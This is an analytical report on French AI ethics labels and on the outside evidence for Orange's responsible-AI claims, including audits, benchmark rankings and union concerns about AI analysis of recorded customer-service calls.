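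Giblas said the association also had links with a German counterpart. A French government document names Positive AI as the French partner in the European Trustworthy AI Foundation, which aims to take the work of Confiance.ai abroad. The other partners include research centres in Germany, Greece, Norway and Canada. Sopra Steria had also taken part in Confiance.ai, so the association seems to have drawn on an existing group of French specialists.

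Sopra Steria's renewal covered 2025, but a limited search did not establish whether the Positive AI association or its label is still active in 2026. On this evidence, Positive AI was more successful at helping members share methods than at awarding labels.

### Competition from other labels

Positive AI also entered a crowded field. Arborus' *Strategy meeting on IA Labels in France* describes a meeting on labelling strategy at the French economy ministry, where Arborus learned that France had more AI labels than any other country in Europe. A company that wanted outside recognition had several options, and these three are useful comparisons:

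| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who audits | A company that has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive AI label | Governance and AI models | An outside body that the founders have not named | None found |
| LNE certification | How a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI | LNE, France's national testing laboratory | Axionable |
| Labelia label | An organisation's practices in responsible AI | Labelia Labs, an independent association | Artefact, Ekimetrics |
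| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | Separate certification bodies | BCG |

LNE is the most open about its rules. Anyone can download the requirements for its *Certification of processes for AI*, so customers can find out what a certified company had to do. According to an LNE leaflet, follow-up audits take place every year, starting twelve months after certification. These audits partly address the problem of drift, although a company with sound processes can still produce a bad model. The scheme is for developers, suppliers and integrators of AI, whereas Positive AI was open to any company that managed AI systems, including companies that bought them from others.

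Labelia resembles Positive AI more closely, because practitioners wrote its test too. Artefact (2022) reports that Labelia Labs brought together more than 100 data and AI professionals from 25 companies and organisations to work on its framework. Artefact received the intermediate level after a three-phase audit and was the third company in Europe to earn the label. Ekimetrics' *Responsible AI* (2023) reports an award at the advanced level, based on more than 35 criteria. The levels let a company start with a modest award and clients see how far it got. Any one organisation also has less influence over a test written by 25 organisations than over one written by four.

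ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, so its certificate is useful to companies that work in many countries. The standard requires an organisation to set up a management system for AI, with procedures for handling risks, and to keep improving it. BCG (2026) announced in January that it was among the first 100 organisations in the world to obtain the certificate, but did not name the certification body. It told clients they could be confident that all its AI work met recognised standards of governance and risk. This is a generous reading, since a certificate for a management system does not show that anyone tested each piece of work.

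BCG's choice suggests that a French label might have struggled because a founder with clients around the world had more use for a certificate those clients would recognise. Companies also had to use the same budgets and staff to comply with the AI Act. This does not prove that the founders lost interest, and a company can hold several labels, but each new scheme made it harder for Positive AI to become the reference Orsini-Sharps had hoped for.

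The known holders also suggest that such labels appeal most to companies that sell AI services to other businesses. Axionable was the first to obtain LNE's certification, according to ActuIA, and had 50 employees who provided AI services. Artefact, Ekimetrics and BCG also sell data or AI expertise to other companies, so an award helps them win work. A shopper choosing a mobile plan or a shampoo is much less likely to ask how the seller manages its algorithms. Orange Business would therefore have had a stronger commercial reason than Orange France to seek the label. CNP Assurances is an exception, but it too presented its award as a guarantee for clients and business partners.

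Positive AI had one potential advantage over these schemes because it promised to examine models as well as governance. A company's management system can look excellent in its documentation even if its recommender steers women away from sport. An auditor who tested the recommender would be much more likely to discover this. If the association had published how it tested models and what counted as a failure, customers could have learned something from its label that they can't learn from a certificate for good processes.

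### What the label could do under the AI Act

A voluntary label does not make a company compliant with the AI Act. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Positive AI's framework has no such status, and a regulator could still fine a company that held the label.

The work needed to earn a label can still help a company prepare for the AI Act. To pass a serious audit, a company would need to know which AI systems it uses, who is responsible for each, what data they rely on and how staff can correct them. It would need much of the same information to meet the law's requirements for high-risk systems. Malakoff Humanis described the association as anticipating the AI Act, which is fair as long as nobody assumes that preparing for the law means complying with it. Authorities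 must also consider a company's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine, so good audit records might reduce the amount.

A label could add a check that the law does not require. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance without an outside body. An independent audit would protect customers better, provided that the auditor examined the system that scored them.

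The benefit could be even greater where the AI Act does not apply. An auditor could apply Positive AI's questions about fairness and human intervention to Orange Money's loans in Africa just as well as to a French phone contract, but Orange has not said that it would seek the label for those loans.

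## What outside evidence is there that Orange keeps its promises?

Outsiders have looked at some of Orange's promises, mostly by examining its policies and procedures. The certification company Bureau Veritas has audited Orange's efforts against discrimination, and researchers have compared its published policies with those of other companies. Two unions have written about how it uses AI on its staff. None of them tested Orange's broadest claim, that it develops 100% of its new AI solutions according to the charter's principles.

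### The 100% claim

Orange gives the 100% figure on a web page without saying who counted the solutions, how many there were, or what period the count covered. "New" leaves out systems that were already running. A "solution" might be a product for sale, an internal tool or any project with a model in it. "Developed" refers to work before launch, so the figure could stay at 100% even if a system later went wrong.

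Orange does not say whether it means that every new project goes through its ethics procedure or, more ambitiously, that every new system satisfies all six principles. An auditor could verify the first claim by checking that each launched project has a review record. Verifying the second would require first deciding what counts as fair or transparent enough.

Orange documents some other figures more carefully than its AI training total. In a footnote in its *2025 Yearbook*, it explains that the share of supplier contracts with a social responsibility clause is based on data from a scope representing 96% of revenues. It gives no such note for AI training, and the training figures are confusing. Orange reports 60,000 employees with AI training in the Yearbook, but more than 81,000 with training in data and AI on another page. That page is probably older, because it gives a lower number of users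 for Dinootoo, the staff AI tool. The two training totals presumably count different courses.

An audited figure would most likely appear in Orange's annual registration document. Orange (2026) filed the 2025 edition, which includes a Sustainability Statement, with France's financial markets regulator on 2 April. EU law requires an outside auditor to check such statements, but only for "limited assurance". This means the auditor does less work than it would on the accounts and reports whether anything it saw suggests that the statement is materially wrong. Orange's notice of the filing mentions AI only as something the group offers to business customers, and the page with the 100% claim does not refer to the document. The European reporting standards have no section on AI, so a company can follow them without disclosing how many AI systems it has reviewed. If Orange published an assured count,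 readers could trust the number but still would not know how good the reviews were.

Orange's directors can ask for documents that outsiders never see. Jacques Aschenbroich, who was stepping down as chairman, wrote in the Yearbook that the board oversaw the introduction of AI in 2025 within a framework that reflects the group's ethical commitments. He gave no example of a decision the board made.

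### What the GEEIS-AI audit covers

GEEIS-AI (Gender Equality European & International Standard – Artificial Intelligence) is the main outside audit that Orange cites for its work on AI. According to *Orange 1st company to obtain the GEEIS-AI label*, the Arborus endowment fund created the label and chose Bureau Veritas Certification to carry out the audits. Orange was the first company to receive the label, after signing the Inclusive AI charter of April 2020.

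According to Orange, Bureau Veritas assessed the company's efforts to design, develop and use AI in a way that promotes diversity and avoids discrimination. The label's requirements cover AI systems from design to operation. They apply particularly to human resources, where the aim is to keep processes free of bias and bring more varied people into AI jobs. This focus is sensible because a biased recruitment tool can keep someone from getting a job.

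Neither Orange nor Arborus listed the systems that Bureau Veritas examined or gave results for men and women, so the award does not show how biased any product is. The label mostly relates to one of the charter's six principles, equity and non-discrimination, because it is not about privacy, security or energy use.

Orange's first award also came before the 2022 charter, which cites it as supporting evidence. The award therefore shows that Orange had started work on discrimination early, but not whether it later followed the charter. The renewal is more relevant. Orange says that it renewed the label in early 2025 and that the label now covers its generative AI practices, but it does not explain how the auditor assessed them. An auditor can count and compare a credit model's answers, but a chatbot's bias may lie in its tone or in what it leaves out, and finding it takes many paired questions.

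Orange had held the label for more than a year when Laetitia Orsini-Sharps described the recommender that had treated sport as a men's product. She did not say when the fault arose, so the audit may have missed it, or the work for the label may have helped Orange find it.

Orange is a founding member of the fund that owns the label, which raises the same doubt as its role in Positive AI. Bureau Veritas is a separate company, but it applies the rules it is given. The public accounts of the first audit, from Arborus and Orange, are not independent of each other either. They use much the same wording and the same quotation from Elizabeth Tchoungui, then Orange's director of social responsibility. A summary of the findings written by Bureau Veritas would be better evidence than both.

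### How Orange compares with other companies

Rankings are more independent of Orange, but their researchers mostly assess what companies publish. The three below measure different things, and only the first is specifically about AI.

| Assessment | Year | Orange's result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Benchmarking Alliance, ethical AI data | 2024 | Yes on 6 of 7 criteria | AI principles and how companies apply them |
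| World Benchmarking Alliance, Digital Inclusion Benchmark | 2023 | 71 out of 100 | Access, skills, trustworthy use and innovation |
| Ranking Digital Rights, Corporate Accountability Index | 2020 | 27 out of 100 | Disclosed policies on free expression and privacy |

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies on social and environmental goals, assessed Orange using AI data collected up to September 2024. It found that Orange had its own AI principles, committed to them, published them in a separate document and included human rights in them. It also found that Orange had a committee that oversees ethical AI and described how it puts ethics into practice. BT and Deutsche Telekom met the same six criteria, and the Dutch operator KPN met three.

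These answers are less informative than they look. For Orange, the World Benchmarking Alliance dated the principles to 2019 and linked to a company factsheet from 2021, so it does not seem to have assessed the 2022 charter. It gave the same answers, based on the same factsheet, for Sonatel, Orange's subsidiary in Senegal, so they reveal little about what happens there. If the committee it had in mind was Orange's Data and AI Ethics Council, "oversees" overstates the role of an advisory body.

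Orange's one "no" was for human rights impact assessments of AI. In these, a company works out whose rights a system could harm, how badly, and what it will do about it, ideally after talking to the people concerned. Few companies got a "yes" here, though Microsoft, SAP and the Japanese operator SoftBank did. A "no" may only mean that the researchers found no public evidence, and Orange's internal reviews could include some of the same checks.

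The gap matters for credit scoring. From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use AI to score people's credit. Orange says that regulation is "catching up" with commitments it has already made, but the Alliance could not find this kind of assessment at Orange.

*Orange (formerly France Telecom)*, a company profile by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the older scores. Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme on technology companies, gave Orange 36 out of 100 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. The 2020 edition added questions on algorithms and targeted advertising, so the fall may not mean that Orange got worse. Both scores predate the Council and the charter, and Ranking Digital Rights has since moved telecom companies to a separate scorecard. The 27 is useful mainly as a baseline from before the charter, when Orange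 disclosed little of what these researchers thought users needed to know.

Orange did much better on digital inclusion, scoring 80 out of 100 in 2020 and 2021 and 71 in 2023, according to BHRC. Companies earn points on that benchmark for widening access to digital technology and teaching people to use it, which a large operator in Africa is well placed to do. A company can score well on it and still score poorly on privacy.

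### Recorded calls in customer service

The most specific allegation comes from FOCom, the telecom branch of the union Force Ouvrière, and concerns a new tool meant to assist telephone advisers and develop their skills. *Utilisation de l'IA chez Orange* (Remond, 2026) set out the union's position on 17 July. FOCom says that advisers' calls are listened to constantly, and that one call in two is recorded and analysed.

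The union argues that Orange did not tell staff clearly enough when the recordings take place, what they are for, or how the AI analyses a conversation. It also questions why the company needs so many calls, how it keeps certain conversations confidential, and whether the system complies with data protection law. FOCom appears to say it has taken the matter to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, but its sentence about this is missing the verb.

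This is one side of a dispute, as Remond includes no reply from Orange and reports no decision by the CNIL or a court. Remond also does not say how many advisers use the tool or which document the one-in-two figure comes from. He writes that staff representatives had raised warnings, so Orange must have told them something about the project. The disagreement may be about how much Orange explained, and to whom.

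Some of the background matches Orange's own statements. In the Yearbook, Orange lists six uses of AI in customer service that it is testing or introducing, including real-time support for advisers and "advanced contact center analytics". It does not say there whether these two tools record calls, or how many calls they record.

The complaint is serious because of how many calls the tool would analyse. If an adviser answered 40 calls a day, an invented but plausible number, the tool would analyse 20 of them every day, whereas a supervisor might listen to a few each month. Under the CNIL's guidance, employers can generally listen to or record calls occasionally for training or quality, but not permanently or systematically. Much would depend on whether "listening" means that software follows the call to suggest answers, which an adviser might welcome, or that Orange keeps and studies what the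 adviser said, which the adviser might resent.

### Would the practice break the charter?

If FOCom's account is right, the most relevant principle in the charter is human autonomy, which mentions AI in the workplace. A tool that finds the right answer during a difficult call could give an adviser more freedom, but one that analyses half of all calls could make the adviser stick to a script, particularly if managers see the results. FOCom does not say whether managers see them. The charter does not address another practice FOCom reports, in which Orange asks staff to feed and correct AI tools that may later threaten their jobs.

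To meet its privacy principle, Orange would need a clear purpose for the recordings and would have to collect no more than it needs. Half of all calls is a lot to record for training, and Orange would have to explain why a smaller sample would not be enough. A CNIL finding against Orange would be strong evidence that it had broken this principle.

Transparency is less clear, because Orange spells out a commitment only to customers. Staff could still point to the announcement of the charter, where Orange said that its ethical approach "benefits its customers and employees alike". The commitment to customers could also apply, because they are on these calls too, and a caller who hears that Orange may record the conversation for quality purposes would not necessarily realise that AI will analyse it.

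The case also shows that Orange's 100% claim guarantees little. If Orange counts the tool as a new AI solution, the claim includes it among those developed according to the charter. In that case, either the union is wrong about what Orange told its staff, the charter allows a company to introduce such a tool without explaining it properly, or the figure is incorrect. Outsiders would need to see Orange's review of the project to know which explanation is right.

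FOCom raises an issue that a gender equality label could also easily miss. It cites a March 2026 International Labour Organization report, which found that jobs held mostly by women are almost twice as exposed to generative AI as those held mostly by men. Many women work in customer service, and according to Remond, Orange wants AI to augment 100% of its interactions with customers. Orange could put more women's jobs than men's at risk even if it removed every bias from its software.

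### The works council consultation

CFE-CGC Orange's *Intelligence artificielle chez Orange* (2026), published on 30 June, was less confrontational. It set out how the union's representatives would judge the group's AI strategy when Orange consulted its central works council. The union called the announced topics, including governance, ethics and transparency, the right ones, and did not accuse Orange of breaking a promise.

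The union's criteria are more demanding than the charter in several places. When AI is used in recruitment, training or evaluation, the union wants effective human supervision. It also wants staff to be able to have decisions explained and traced, and to appeal them, which the charter doesn't offer. The union wants Orange to measure AI's energy and water use and update the figures regularly, while the charter only cites general environmental targets.

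CFE-CGC Orange also asks which skills employees will lose as AI takes over research, writing and programming, and how Orange will preserve the essential ones. It wants the company to consider autonomy, mental load and cooperation between teams before calling a project a success. If AI saves time, the union wants to discuss whether that time goes to customers, training or better working conditions.

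FOCom's article, two and a half weeks later, does not mention a result of the consultation. French law does not require management to follow a works council's opinion, but the council can appoint an expert and ask for information that Orange does not publish. Some of its members also work with the tools every day and could compare the company's account of a project with what happens on the calls. Outsiders cannot do this from the label's public announcements or the rankings.
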